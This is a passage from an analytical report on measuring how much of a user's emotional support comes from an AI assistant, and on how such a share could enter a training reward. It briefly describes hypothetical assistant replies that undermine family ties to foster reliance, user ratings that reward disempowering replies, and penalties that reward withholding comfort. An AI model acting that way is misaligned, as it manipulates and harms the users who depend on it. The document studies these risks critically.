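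Ajrouch and colleagues' method for calculating shares of a network would need adjusting to measure an assistant's share. To find the percentage of family members, for example, they divide the number of relatives by the number of network members they asked about, up to ten. People fill in the outer circle last, so an assistant there would be left out of the calculation for anyone who had already named ten others. This could happen often, since 46 residents of a senior housing community named an average of 12.5 people in one of their studies.

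Some versions of the exercise already include more than individual people. *Study protocol for 'The Project About Loneliness and Social networks (PALS)'* (Band, Ewings and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned trial in which trained facilitators would help lonely or isolated people draw their circles. Participants could put healthcare professionals, local groups and pets on the map, and a chatbot can be added in the same way. Some users might add one without prompting, since a third of the companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) consider their bot a friend. Researchers would need a rule for counting several chatbots. Someone with five human confidants and three chatbot personas could enter the personas separately, for an AI share of 38%, or as a single AI, for 17%.

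### Ratings by source

Questionnaires can measure perceived support without asking for any names. *Multidimensional Scale of Perceived Social Support* (Zimet, Dahlem and colleagues, 1988) uses twelve statements, which people rate from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree). Four are about family (such as "I can talk about my problems with my family"), four about friends and four about an unnamed "special person". Averaging each set of four gives a separate score for each source.

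This separation makes a share conceivable. RAND's *Social Support Survey Instrument*, by contrast, asks how often "someone" is available to listen or to confide in. A high score could come from a sister, a chatbot or both, and researchers cannot divide it between the two.

A researcher could add four statements about an AI assistant to Zimet and colleagues' twelve. If Maya scored 6 for family, 5 for friends, 6 for a special person and 5 for the assistant, the assistant's share would be 5/22, or 23%. But someone who gets no support from anyone and very strongly disagrees with all sixteen statements would score 1 for every source, giving the assistant a share of 25%, higher than Maya's. Renumbering the answers from 0 to 6 removes this problem, but a score of 6 still wouldn't necessarily mean twice as much support as a score of 3.

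The scores for different sources may also be correlated. Vicary and colleagues gave the original scale to their students and found correlations above 0.80 between the family, friends and special-person scores, so they used only the overall average. If people who rate one source highly tend to rate the others highly too, a share based on these ratings will differ little between people. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may also have it in mind when rating "my friends", which would count the assistant's support as human support.

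Perceived support is still worth measuring for its own sake. Among the students Vicary and colleagues studied, those who felt more supported had milder symptoms of depression and anxiety, regardless of how large or varied their networks were.

### A scale for support from AI

Some researchers have begun to use questionnaires to measure support from AI. Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, developed an AI-Support Scale with 1,090 participants in China. They adapted questions from a scale for online support, then ran a factor analysis, which groups questions people tend to answer alike. The final 26 questions fell into four groups: emotional and esteem support, companionship, information, and practical help.

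The participants also answered questions about human support from the Berlin Social Support Scales. Wang-Sun and colleagues sorted the participants into five groups by how they used AI. The largest group, with 378 people, had the highest scores for emotional support and companionship from AI. It also had the lowest average score for support received from people, 1.76, compared with 3.58 in the group that drew least on AI. The researchers did not test the correlation, and the pattern would fit either AI displacing human support or people using AI to compensate for a lack of it.

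With a score for AI support and a score for human support, it is tempting to calculate S for each group. The results make no sense:

| Group | Emotional support from AI | Support received from people | "Share" from A / (A + H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest emotional use of AI | 1.02 | 1.76 | 37% |
| Moderate to low use | 0.02 | 2.37 | 1% |
| Lowest use | -1.36 | 3.58 | -61% |

The AI scores are standardized, so zero is the sample's average and negative scores are below average. The middle group gets an average amount of emotional support from AI, yet its "share" is about 1%, and the group that uses AI least has a negative share.

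Going back to the original answers would remove the negative numbers, but A and H still couldn't be added because they are in different units. A point on a questionnaire about AI doesn't represent the same amount of comfort as a point on a different questionnaire about people. The human score in this study also covers support in general, while the AI score covers only emotional support. A meaningful ratio would require asking the same question about the assistant and about each person, for the same period.

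### Diaries

Daily diaries can provide such a question. In *Neural responses to conflicting self- and partner-directed feedback*, members of couples answered "How much support did you receive from your partner today?" each evening on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). Maya could answer it for every source, including the assistant. If she gave her sister a 3, the assistant a 2 and her friend a 1 one day, the assistant's share for that day would be 2/6, or 33%. Because 0 means no support, a source that gave her none would add nothing to the total. Maya would still have to decide whether a 2 means half as much comfort as a 4.

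Other diaries use yes-or-no answers. In *My willpower belief and yours*, couples reported each day whether their partner had helped them with a worry or problem, answering separately for emotional and practical support. The separate answers make it easy to leave out practical help. But *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* points out that a "no" can mean either a quiet day when nobody needed comfort or a bad day when a partner was unkind. A diary used to compute S would have the same problem if it recorded only the support Maya received. Her S would stay at 40% even if there were ten more occasions when she wanted comfort and nobody gave it.

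A diary that divides the day into episodes fits the formula best. In *Did you really need to ask?*, participants in Singapore and the United States listed everything they had done the day before as episodes with start and stop times, and marked those in which they had given or received support. Over a month, a diary like this could produce Maya's figures of 40 episodes of comfort, 16 of them with the assistant, for a share of 40%.

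Researchers can also use the start and stop times to calculate the assistant's share in minutes. If her exchanges with the assistant average 5 minutes and her talks with people average 20, she gets 80 minutes of support from the assistant and 480 from people, so the assistant's share is 14%. Counting minutes gives more weight to long conversations, such as an evening with her sister, but it also includes time that provides little support, such as a friend's long digressions.

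Sometimes one episode has two sources, as when Maya types to the assistant while waiting for her sister to call back. *Emotion Regulation Convoys* addresses a similar overlap in how people manage their feelings. Participants could report several tactics on one occasion, and the researchers divided the number of times someone used each tactic by the number of occasions, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. If 5 of Maya's episodes involved both the assistant and a person, she would have 35 separate episodes, 46% of them with the assistant and 69% with people. To keep S between 0 and 100%, a researcher could count each source's part in an episode separately, which brings back the total of 40 and the share of 40%.

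A diary is the most direct way to measure received support but also the most demanding. Maya would have to write down 24 private conversations a month, and she would forget some.

### Whom someone turns to first

The General Social Survey has also asked about first choices. In its *down1a* question, people imagine feeling a bit down or depressed and wanting to talk about it, and the interviewer asks, "Who would you turn to first for help?" The options include various relatives, a close friend, a member of the clergy, a family doctor, "someone else" and "no one". An AI isn't on the list, so someone who would turn to a chatbot first has to pick "someone else" or perhaps "no one".

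ARK (2001) reports survey answers to nearly the same question from Northern Ireland, where 44% would turn first to a husband, wife or partner, 15% to a close friend and 8% to the family doctor. These are shares of a population. Each person gave one answer, so an individual's share for any source could only be 0% or 100%.

To measure the assistant's share for one user, a researcher would have to ask about many worries, one at a time. Suppose Maya's 40 occasions came from ten separate worries, and she took six to the assistant first and four to a person first. By this definition, the assistant's share is 60%.

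### Which share comes closest to reliance?

Maya's month now has six different shares:

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, weighted by circle | 1 of 12 points | 8% |
| Minutes of support | 80 of 560 | 14% |
| Confidants | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Availability for emotional support | 2 of 8 points | 25% |
| Episodes of support | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| First choice for each worry | 6 of 10 | 60% |

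The share of first choices comes closest to measuring reliance, because reliance partly means how readily someone turns to the assistant. The number of episodes also depends on how many conversations a worry takes and who starts them. If Maya needs three calls with her sister to work through one worry, H rises by three, although she decided where to take that worry only once. If her sister calls to ask how she is, H rises even though Maya didn't turn to anyone. The share of confidants is an even less direct measure of reliance, since it would stay at 17% whether she consulted the assistant once a month or every hour.

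First choices can also be misleading. Maya may open the assistant first because it is 2 a.m. and her sister is asleep, then get most of her comfort from her sister in the morning. She may also take six small irritations to the assistant and save the four serious worries for people. To check for the second possibility, researchers could adapt questions from Vicary and colleagues, who asked students how likely they would be to seek help from each of 12 sources, once for personal or emotional problems and again for suicidal thoughts. Adding an AI as a thirteenth source could show whether someone would rely on it in a crisis.

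A person's first choice also reveals little about the other part of reliance, which is how badly they would cope without the assistant. Asking for a second choice would show whether Dan would go to his brother next or to no one.

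## How accurate are people's reports of their support?

All six of Maya's shares depend on her remembering her support correctly and being willing to describe it. Sociologists have argued for years over whether Americans do either when they answer the General Social Survey's question about whom they discuss important matters with. They disagree mostly about the respondents who named nobody. If one of these respondents also used an assistant, their S would be 100%, the same as Dan's.

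### A quarter of Americans with no one to talk to

*Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) compared the number of confidants named by 1,531 people in 1985 and 1,467 people in 2004. Interviewers used the same wording in both years. The average fell from 2.94 to 2.08, the proportion who named nobody rose from 10.0% to 24.6%, and the most common answer changed from three names to none. The researchers warned that the data might overstate the number of isolated people, but concluded that Americans' networks had shrunk.

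Fischer (2009), in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks*, argued that the rise in people naming no confidants was almost surely an artifact of how the survey was run. Other answers in the same survey series contradicted it. In 2002, only 5% of people said they had no friend or relative they felt close enough to discuss personal problems with, even though interviewers had told them not to count co-workers or family at home. In 2004, 225 people who named no confidants also answered a question about their contacts, and 80% of them said they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives outside work and home.

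Some of the people who named nobody were also very unlikely to be loners. In the 1980s surveys, 102 respondents were married, had postgraduate degrees and struck the interviewer as friendly, and all of them named someone. In 2004, 18% of the 88 respondents who fit this description named nobody, not even their spouse.

Fischer considered two main explanations. The first was that some people may have said "no one" to end the interview sooner, having learned that each answer led to more questions. Just before asking about confidants in 2004, interviewers had asked which organizations people belonged to, then requested the address and telephone number of one of them and the name of one of its leaders. But people who belonged to no organizations, and so never got those follow-ups, also named nobody about four times as often in 2004 as in 1987.

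The other explanation was a technical error that randomly turned some people's answers into zeros. To test this, Fischer changed a random 20% of the 1985 answers to zero. After that change, 27% of people named nobody, close to the 25% in the real 2004 data.

An error like this would badly distort an assistant's share. If everyone in these surveys had used one assistant and interviewers had added it to each list, its average share in 1985 would have been 34%, based on Fischer's figures and counting "six or more" names as six. The simulated error alone would have raised that share to 47%, close to the 49% given by the answers recorded in 2004.

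### The authors' reply

The survey's staff did find a much smaller error. They had recorded 41 people who refused to answer as naming nobody. In the corrected data, the proportion naming nobody still rose from 8.1% to 22.6%. The two sides give different accounts of how the error was found. Fischer says it was found shortly after he sent a draft of the critique to the authors and the survey's director. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and Marginals*, say it was found after they reported suspicious zeros, which they had noticed while re-interviewing some of the 2004 respondents.

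McPherson and colleagues agreed that the 2004 data contained too many zeros, but denied that this explained the whole decline. Their statistical model allowed for both real zeros, which occur because people gain and lose confidants, and zeros with other causes, such as fatigue or a recording mistake. The model estimated 42 excess zeros in 1985 and 208 in 2004. With all of these removed, the proportion naming nobody still rose from 6% to 10%.

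Their best evidence comes from the people who named someone. If an error had only turned random answers into zeros, the remaining answers should look like those from 1985. But Fischer's own table implies that people who named anyone gave about 3.3 names on average in 1985 and about 2.7 in 2004. A purely random error can't explain that drop, although tired respondents stopping at two names could.

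Fatigue or some other problem with the 2004 interviews seems likely. In 2006, 839 of the same people answered the question again by telephone, and Fischer reports that their answers were closer to those of the 1985 respondents than to their own from 2004. McPherson pointed out that the publicity about the first study, the switch to the telephone and the loss of many respondents could all have affected this result.

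The 2010 survey gave results between the two. *Important Matters in Political Context* (Lee and Bearman, 2017) reports that 13% of people named nobody that year and that the average was 2.42 names. So most of the jump in isolation was probably an artifact, but some of the fall in the number of names may have been real.

### Who asks, and when

Before this dispute, Marsden (2001) had shown in *Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator* that the number of names people give depends on the interviewer. In the 1998 survey, 193 interviewers asked people to name their good friends. Three interviewers got no names from anybody, and another got more than five from everybody. Many interviewers saw only a few people, so these extremes are partly chance. After adjusting for this, Marsden still found a gap of about 20% of the average network size between interviewers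 at the 25th and 75th percentiles for number of names. If Maya's reported H varied this much, an interviewer might record 19 occasions instead of 24, and her share would be 46% instead of 40%.

Differences between interviewers accounted for about 15% of the variation in the number of names people gave, compared with an average of about 1% for survey questions. These differences mattered much less in a separate random sample, where interviewers just asked people how many good friends they had. An interviewer collecting names can press for one more or move on, so there is more room for effort to vary.

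Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin later argued that this had happened in 2004. They report significant interviewer effects in both the 2004 and 2010 surveys (abstract reprinted in Lewis, 2013, *Buddy system*). Some interviewers found improbably high levels of isolation, apparently because they failed to collect the names. Lee and Bearman accept that some interviewers recorded too many isolated people but think it very unlikely that this explains the decline.

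Lee and Bearman attribute the low number of names in the 2004 survey to the presidential election. That survey ran from August to early January, whereas the 1985, 1987 and 2010 surveys ran in the spring or summer of years without a presidential election. When politics is in the news, they argue, people take "important matters" to mean political matters, which they discuss with fewer people. The number of names people gave fell as the first presidential debate approached and recovered afterward, and the dip was sharper among those who were very interested in politics. In a separate experiment in 2006, people asked whom they talked to about government and elections gave an average of 2.14 names, while those asked about things that were important to them gave 2.74.

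The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not strong. The difference in the 2006 experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only about 15 people a day answered the 2004 survey around the time of the debate. The election also can't explain why people gave fewer names in the summer of 2010 than in 1985.

Earlier survey questions can also prompt people to recall more names, for example by making them think of their family or neighborhood. Brashears, who co-wrote the original study, found this in an experiment that Lee and Bearman describe. A developer who surveyed users about their support would face the same problem. If it moved the support question from the end of a long survey to just after a question about family, H might rise and S might fall for thousands of users whose lives hadn't changed.

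### The people who come to mind

People also interpret the question in different ways. *Weak ties and the core discussion network* (Small, 2013) describes a small study in which 43% of 50 respondents took the question literally, 28% thought of people they had general discussions with, and 13% thought of people close or important to them. Other researchers found that some people's latest "important matter" was getting a haircut.

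To test whether the people named are those who matter most, Small asked 991 Americans in an online survey to name their discussion partners, then to list up to five relatives and five other people who were important to them. They named an average of 1.69 discussion partners and 4.2 important people, and 45% of the discussion partners were not on the list of important people. Respondents also left many important people off the list of discussion partners when they had room for more names.

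Small asked who was important rather than who was close, reasoning that anyone close is very likely to be important, but that someone can consider their mother important without being close to her. The proportion of discussion partners who weren't close is therefore probably higher than 45%.

Another group in the survey described the last time they had discussed something important. About 20% had chosen the other person for their knowledge of the topic, and 15% because the person was available when they needed to talk. In each case, 59% of the people chosen were not important to the respondent. People may take important matters to an assistant for the same reasons, since it can discuss almost anything and is available at any hour, without feeling attached to it.

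Comfort from a colleague Maya hardly knows counts toward H as much as comfort from her sister, so it doesn't matter for S that people's confidants include some they aren't close to. A list of discussion partners can still mislead, because it may include a colleague who only explained the pension plan and omit the sister who comforted Maya a dozen times.

### What people would rather not say

Some people may remember their confidants but prefer not to name them. *Social Isolation by Design*, a 2026 analysis of surveys in Taiwan, examined answers to a question closer to emotional support than the American one. Interviewers asked people whom they most often talked to about personal matters, worries or private concerns. The proportion who named nobody rose from 6% in 1997 to 32% in 2017.

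The 2017 interviewers also asked how often people gossiped, felt jealous of others' good fortune or wanted to take advantage of someone. Almost everyone does at least one of these things sometimes, so the researchers treated denials as a sign of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. People who gave more virtuous answers named fewer confidants and were more likely to name none, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and other characteristics. The researchers suggest that these people think it improper to discuss their private relationships with a stranger. The proportion denying all three faults rose from 27% in 2006 to 48% in 2017, so a growing reluctance to discuss relationships with interviewers might explain part of the apparent rise in isolation.

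This is plausible, but the data can't establish it. The 1997 survey didn't include the questions about faults, so nobody knows how reticent people were then. Someone who truly never gossips may also have fewer conversations about private matters. People who admitted to jealousy also named fewer confidants, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look good.

Chatbot users may also be reluctant to disclose how much support they get from people or from the assistant. Maya might be embarrassed to tell an interviewer how often she confides in a chatbot, which would lower her reported A and therefore S. If the assistant asked about her friends, she might reasonably feel that they were none of its business and refuse to answer. Recording that refusal as zero would raise S to 100%.

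### Expecting support, getting it and noticing it

A developer could ask Maya whether she has people she can turn to, instead of asking for names or counts. This measures perceived support, which is a poor guide to received support. *The relationship between self-reported received and perceived social support* (Haber, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) combined results from 23 sources that had measured both. The average correlation was 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Individual results ranged from 0.01 to 0.64. At 0.35, differences in received support account for about 12% of the differences in perceived support.

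Perceived and received support can easily differ. Someone going through a divorce, for example, may get a lot of comfort and still feel it isn't enough. According to *Social support and psychological adjustment*, a synthesis of 60 meta-analyses, perceived support is more strongly associated with psychological adjustment than received support is. A developer might therefore have good reason to care about perceived support, but can't use it to fill in H.

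Haber and colleagues included only studies in which people reported on themselves, so "received" support here means support that people remembered receiving. Researchers have to ask the people who gave support to find out how much recipients miss. In *Invisible support and adjustment to stress*, Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) had both members of couples keep daily diaries while one of them prepared for a bar exam. Many supportive acts appeared in the supporter's diary but not in the recipient's. The researchers call this invisible support and found that it helped the person taking the exam cope.

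Support that people noticed did less good. *Social Support in Context of Bar Exam Preparation* (2009), a later chapter from the same research program, restates the finding that examinees who recognized emotional support from their partner tended to feel more anxious and depressed. *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment* (2006), a diary study of 68 couples in the month before the New York bar exam, also linked noticing emotional support to more anger, anxiety and depressed mood. By contrast, when partners reported giving practical support, examinees were less tired and more energetic.

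Bolger and colleagues propose that awareness of being helped can be distressing, for example because it may make people feel indebted or less capable. But partners may also offer more obvious comfort when they see that a day is going badly, and some of the support that only the giver recorded may not have been very supportive. The diaries show that the giver's and recipient's accounts differ, but they don't show that the giver's is always right.

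Invisible support matters for S because it comes mostly from people. The assistant's comfort, however subtle, leaves a written record that the company can count. Suppose Maya's friend from work notices that she looks worn out and, over lunch, tells a funny story about her own difficult father. Maya feels better but wouldn't report having been comforted. If this happens 8 times in a month, H is 32 instead of 24, and the assistant's share is 33% instead of 40%.

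### How the errors enter the share

Forgetting, fatigue, reticence and invisible support tend to make H too low, which makes S too high. If Maya forgets a third of the support she got from people, H falls from 24 to 16 and S rises from 40% to 50%, even though she received the same support.

A few missed occasions matter most when H is small. The table shows what happens to four users who each went to the assistant 16 times and forgot 4 occasions of support from people:

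| True H | True share | Reported H | Reported share | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 25% | 44 | 27% | 2 |
| 24 | 40% | 20 | 44% | 4 |
| 8 | 67% | 4 | 80% | 13 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 100% | 20 |

Forgetting one occasion raises S by about A / (A + H)². For Maya, with an A of 16 and an H of 24, the increase is 1 percentage point. For someone with the same A and an H of 4, it is 4 points. This comparison assumes that people forget the same number of occasions. If they forget the same fraction instead, the error is largest when S is near 50%, because someone with very little support has little to forget. If an interviewer wrongly records that a person has nobody, as may have happened often in 2004, that person's share is recorded as 100% even if they have plenty of support.

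A small H also makes S unstable, even when nobody forgets anything. If occasions of support come at random, a person who averages 4 a month will often have a month with 2 or 6. With an A of 16, S would be 89% in a month with 2 and 73% in a month with 6. A developer could mistake this difference for a real change in the person's relationships.

Even if people's reports of human support (H) are correct on average, errors in individual reports make the average share (S) too high, because underestimating H raises S by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Suppose Maya had 24 occasions of human support and is equally likely to report 12 or 36. Her average answer is correct, but the two answers give shares of 57% and 31%, which average 44%, while the true share is 40%.

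The company's logs make the result look more precise than it is. They record exactly when Maya opened the assistant and what she typed, so a dashboard might show A as 16 with no margin of error. But someone still has to decide which conversations were emotional support. If a stricter rule counts 12 and a looser one 20, S ranges from 33% to 45% even with H fixed at 24. If H could also be anywhere from 16 to 32, S ranges from 27% to 56%, which a reported share of 40.0% would hide.

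Combining exact logs with memory also creates a bias that memory alone might not. If Maya forgot a third of her support from every source, she would report about 11 occasions with the assistant and 16 with people, and S would still be about 40%. If the company then replaced her 11 with the 16 from its logs, S would rise to 50%, because only the assistant's count would be corrected. It may therefore be better to ask her about support from both the assistant and people, even though the company already knows A. This works only if she forgets both kinds at the same rate, and she may forget two minutes of typing more easily than an evening with her sister.

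## How could the share be turned into a training signal?

Once a developer has chosen a definition of S and found a reasonable way to estimate H, it still has to decide how S should enter the reward. It could penalize the whole share, only the part above a limit, the average across users, or the rise since someone began using the assistant. These versions treat Maya, with a share of 40%, and Dan, with a share of 100%, quite differently.

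### Four versions of the penalty

The plain version replaces the reward R with R − wS, where w is a weight that the developer chooses. Say Maya has quarreled with her sister again, and the developer can predict her share next month after each of three possible replies:

| Reply | R | Predicted S | R − 10S | R − 30S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts her and suggests calling her sister | 8.0 | 38% | 4.2 | -3.4 |
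| Comforts her and adds that it understands her better than her family does | 8.2 | 42% | 4.0 | -4.4 |
| Brushes her off | 6.0 | 30% | 3.0 | -3.0 |

Without a penalty, training favors the reply that criticizes her family. Any penalty weight between 5 and 25 makes it favor the right reply, which suggests calling her sister, but a weight of 30 makes it favor the reply that dismisses her. The range would differ in another conversation, and the developer has to pick one weight for all conversations.

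I made up these ratings, but the pattern is realistic. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. If R comes from users' ratings, it may well reward behavior that the penalty discourages.

The plain penalty also has no stopping point, since lowering a share from 10% to 5% raises the reward as much as lowering it from 90% to 85%. A threshold penalty, R − w × max(0, S − c), applies only to the part of the share above a limit c. With a limit of 50%, Maya's share incurs no penalty and Dan's incurs a penalty of w times 0.5. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* proposes a threshold penalty on mirroring the user's emotions, which gives the model no incentive to become negative toward the user once it is below the threshold. A penalty on S needs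 a threshold for the same reason, because otherwise the assistant could keep raising its reward by being a little colder.

Someone has to choose the limit, though. Research on AI advice defines overreliance fairly clearly as accepting an output that was wrong or harmful. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that comfort has no equivalent test, and that a threshold on intensity would require deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much. It instead defines overreliance by patterns in conversations, such as compulsive or exclusive use. A limit on S does concern exclusivity, but 50% is no easier to justify than 40% or 70%. Errors in A and H could also put Maya's measured share anywhere from 27% to 56%, so she might fall on either side of a 50% limit.

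A third option is a constraint, under which the developer maximizes the average R while keeping the average S at or below c. Language model developers already have a method for this. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a model to be helpful while keeping the expected harmfulness of its replies below a limit. It did so with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a penalty weight that the training process adjusts as it goes. Applied to S, the method would alternate between two steps:

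1. Train the assistant for a while on R − λS, with λ held fixed.
2. Change λ to max(0, λ + η × (average S − c)), where η is a step size.

Say the limit is 50%, the step size is 20 and λ starts at 0. If the average share is 70%, λ rises to 20 × 0.2 = 4. If the share falls to 60% in the next round, it is still over the limit, so λ rises to 6. If it then falls to 45%, λ drops to 5, which gives R more relative weight in training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general rule, which moves the multiplier in the direction of the violation and never lets it fall below zero. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of adjusted reward, subtracting the multiplier times the constrained quantity from each reply's reward. The developer still has to choose c but no longer has to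 guess w.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty weight and applies the penalty only when the average cost of a batch of replies exceeds the limit.

The last option penalizes only the rise in S since the user's first month with the assistant: R − w × max(0, S − S₀), where S₀ is the share in that month. An earlier baseline wouldn't work because A was zero before then, so S was zero for anyone with any human support, and the "rise" would equal S. If Maya's share was 25% in her first month, it has risen by 15 percentage points.

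This version can tell the two possible Dans apart. The Dan who moved to a city where he knew nobody had a share of 100% from the start, so he incurs no penalty. The Dan whose brother used to call might have taken only 4 of his 20 troubles to the assistant in the first month, in which case his share has risen by 80 points. With w at 10 and λ at 6, the four versions cost:

| Version | Maya | Dan, whose brother stopped calling | Dan, who arrived with nobody |
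|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty above 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Constraint, at the current λ | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty on the rise | 1.5 | 8 | 0 |

In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train comforting chatbots by rewarding each reply for how far it moves a simulated user toward feeling supported, rather than for how supported the user feels afterward. They argue that how supported the user feels mostly reflects earlier turns, so rewarding it can give too much credit to a poor reply to someone already doing well and too little to a good reply to someone in a bad state. Dan's 100% share likewise mostly reflects what happened before the reply being scored.

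But the share can rise for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If Maya's friend from work moves abroad and H falls from 24 to 12, the assistant's share of her support rises to 57%, and the penalty pushes the assistant to comfort her less just after her friend has left.

### Withholding comfort or adding people

The assistant can lower S = A / (A + H) by giving less support or by helping the person get more from others. The derivative of S is H / (A + H)² with respect to A and −A / (A + H)² with respect to H. So S falls by about H / (A + H)² for each occasion of support the assistant withholds, and by about A / (A + H)² for each occasion of human support it helps the person get.

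For Maya, withholding comfort once lowers the assistant's share by 24/1,600, or 1.5 percentage points, while getting her sister to comfort her once more lowers it by 16/1,600, or 1.0 point. Withholding comfort is also much easier, because the assistant controls its own replies, while a suggestion to call her sister works only if Maya calls and her sister is kind. If one suggestion in five leads to an extra occasion of comfort, each suggestion lowers the share by about 0.2 points on average.

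A designer worried about displacement would ideally want a transfer, in which Maya takes one trouble to her sister instead of the assistant. A transfer lowers S by 2.5 points, 1.5 because the assistant withholds support and 1 because her sister provides it. If other people step in on a fraction r of the occasions when the assistant withholds support, each occasion lowers S by about 1.5 + r points on average. Even if r is zero and Maya goes without support, S falls by 60% as much as it would in a full transfer.

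The two slopes change a great deal from user to user:

| User | A | H | Share | Fall per occasion withheld (points) | Fall per human occasion added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user with many friends | 2 | 30 | 6% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Maya | 16 | 24 | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Dan, if his brother comforts him once | 20 | 1 | 95% | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Dan | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 5.0 |

While H is zero, withholding comfort from Dan doesn't lower the penalty. This protects him, but it also means the assistant has no incentive to reduce his reliance on it, even though he has nobody else, except by finding someone to comfort him. That incentive is strong in theory, since the first occasion is worth 5 points (4.8 if we calculate the change exactly). But in training, an assistant learns only from outcomes that sometimes happen. If none of its replies ever leads to a person comforting Dan, they all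 get the same penalty, so the penalty can't train it to prefer one reply over another.

The plain penalty rewards the assistant most for withholding support from light users, who rely on it least. This seems backward, and it is a good argument for a threshold. The ratio of the two slopes is H/A, so withholding lowers the penalty more than adding people does when the share is below 50%, and less when it is above. A threshold of 50% or more would therefore apply the penalty only where adding an occasion of human support lowers it more than withholding an occasion of the assistant's support. Withholding would still be easier, but the formula would no longer favor it.

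### Whose share?

Developers train one assistant for everybody, so they have to combine users' shares. The mean of Maya's and Dan's shares is 70%. Their pooled share, which divides the assistant's total support by the total from all sources, is (16 + 20) / (40 + 20), or 60%. Pooling weights users by how many occasions of support they have, so Maya counts twice as much as Dan, and people with little support count least.

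Pooling also removes Dan's protection. If the assistant comforts him 10 times instead of 20, the mean stays at 70%, but the pooled share falls from 60% to 52%. The developer would see progress, although the only change is that Dan, who has nobody else, gets half as much comfort.

A developer can also end up using a third average by accident. Training batches usually consist of conversations rather than people, and heavy users have more conversations. If the developer samples conversations evenly and labels each one with its user's share, Dan appears 20 times for every 16 times Maya does, and the average is 73%. All three averages drop to 40% if Dan quits and the developer stops counting him.

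The constraint is the version most vulnerable to these problems because it limits an average. If the limit on the mean is 50% and Dan is stuck at 100%, the assistant can meet it only by reducing Maya's share to zero. If the limit is 40%, the assistant can't meet it at all, so λ rises every round until the penalty outweighs helpfulness for both Maya and Dan. The effect is smaller with more users, but it persists. If 5% of users have nobody else and the limit is 20%, the other 95% can average at most about 16%. The fixed weight in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* would prevent the penalty's weight from continually increasing, but the average would stay above the limit.

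An average can also look acceptable when some users' shares are too high. An average of 20% could mean that every user gets a fifth of their comfort from the assistant, or that one in five gets all of it there and the rest get none. A developer worried about people like Dan could instead track the proportion of users whose share exceeds, say, 80%.

### A reply tonight, a relationship next month

So far I have assumed that the developer can predict how each reply will change S, which is probably the hardest part. Maya's share for last month is the same whatever the assistant writes tonight, so subtracting it can't change which reply training reinforces. For example, one common training method samples several replies to the same message and scores each against the group's average. If every reply loses 4 points, the average also drops by 4 and the comparison stays the same. The penalty affects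 training only if the developer can attribute later changes in S to particular replies.

Those changes are slow. Maya might read a reply tonight, call her sister on Saturday, and get into the habit of calling over the following months. If the assistant's share of her support falls from 40% to 33%, the cause could be any of the replies in 16 conversations, or her sister's new job with shorter hours. Zhang and colleagues note that even within one supportive conversation, a reply's value often becomes clear only several turns later.

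Researchers try to account for delayed effects, but over very short periods. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) judge a reply by the state of a simulated user one to three turns later, in conversations of at most 10 turns. Their training took 80 steps, so it would take more than six years if they had to wait a month at each step to see what happened in people's lives.

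That is why a developer would almost certainly use simulated users. Simulation also lets researchers return the user to an earlier mental state and try a different reply, which nobody can do with Maya. Bo and colleagues built 500 user profiles for training, each with emotional and cognitive needs that change during the conversation, and had people check whether the simulated reactions were reasonable.

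Neither their simulator nor the one in *MICA* models the friends and relatives a user might turn to instead. A programmer could add a simulated sister, but would then have to specify how likely Maya is to call her if the assistant suggests it, and how likely if the assistant is merely curt. The second number is close to r, which no experiment has measured. If the programmer guesses that people step in whenever the assistant holds back, the assistant will learn from that guess that withholding comfort is harmless.

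The other way to avoid the delay is to stop measuring S during training and instead judge individual conversations for signs that they encourage dependence, as most existing work does.

### The nearest system so far

*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, by Shalima Manir and Tim Oates, appeared in April 2026. It scores each possible reply with this formula:

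U = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Four small language models rate a reply from 1 to 5 on autonomy (how well it supports the user's own decision-making), dependency (the risk that it encourages reliance), and coercion (the risk that it pressures the user). The researchers chose the weights by hand.

The system mostly chooses among replies rather than training the assistant to write better ones. It generates five candidates and sends the one with the highest U. For one of the five, a separate component estimates how vulnerable the user is and makes the wording more conservative if the estimate is high. The researchers built and tested the system with 2,000 synthetic conversations generated from templates covering six situations, such as repeated requests for reassurance and care that turns manipulative.

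On 200 test conversations, the average U rose from 0.16 for the baseline model to 0.41, a gain of 0.25. Very little of this came from dependency:

| Quality | Baseline | Chosen reply | Contribution to the gain in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.791 | 3.811 | 0.020 |
| Dependency | 2.327 | 2.301 | 0.026 |
| Coercion | 2.053 | 1.891 | 0.203 |
| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0 |

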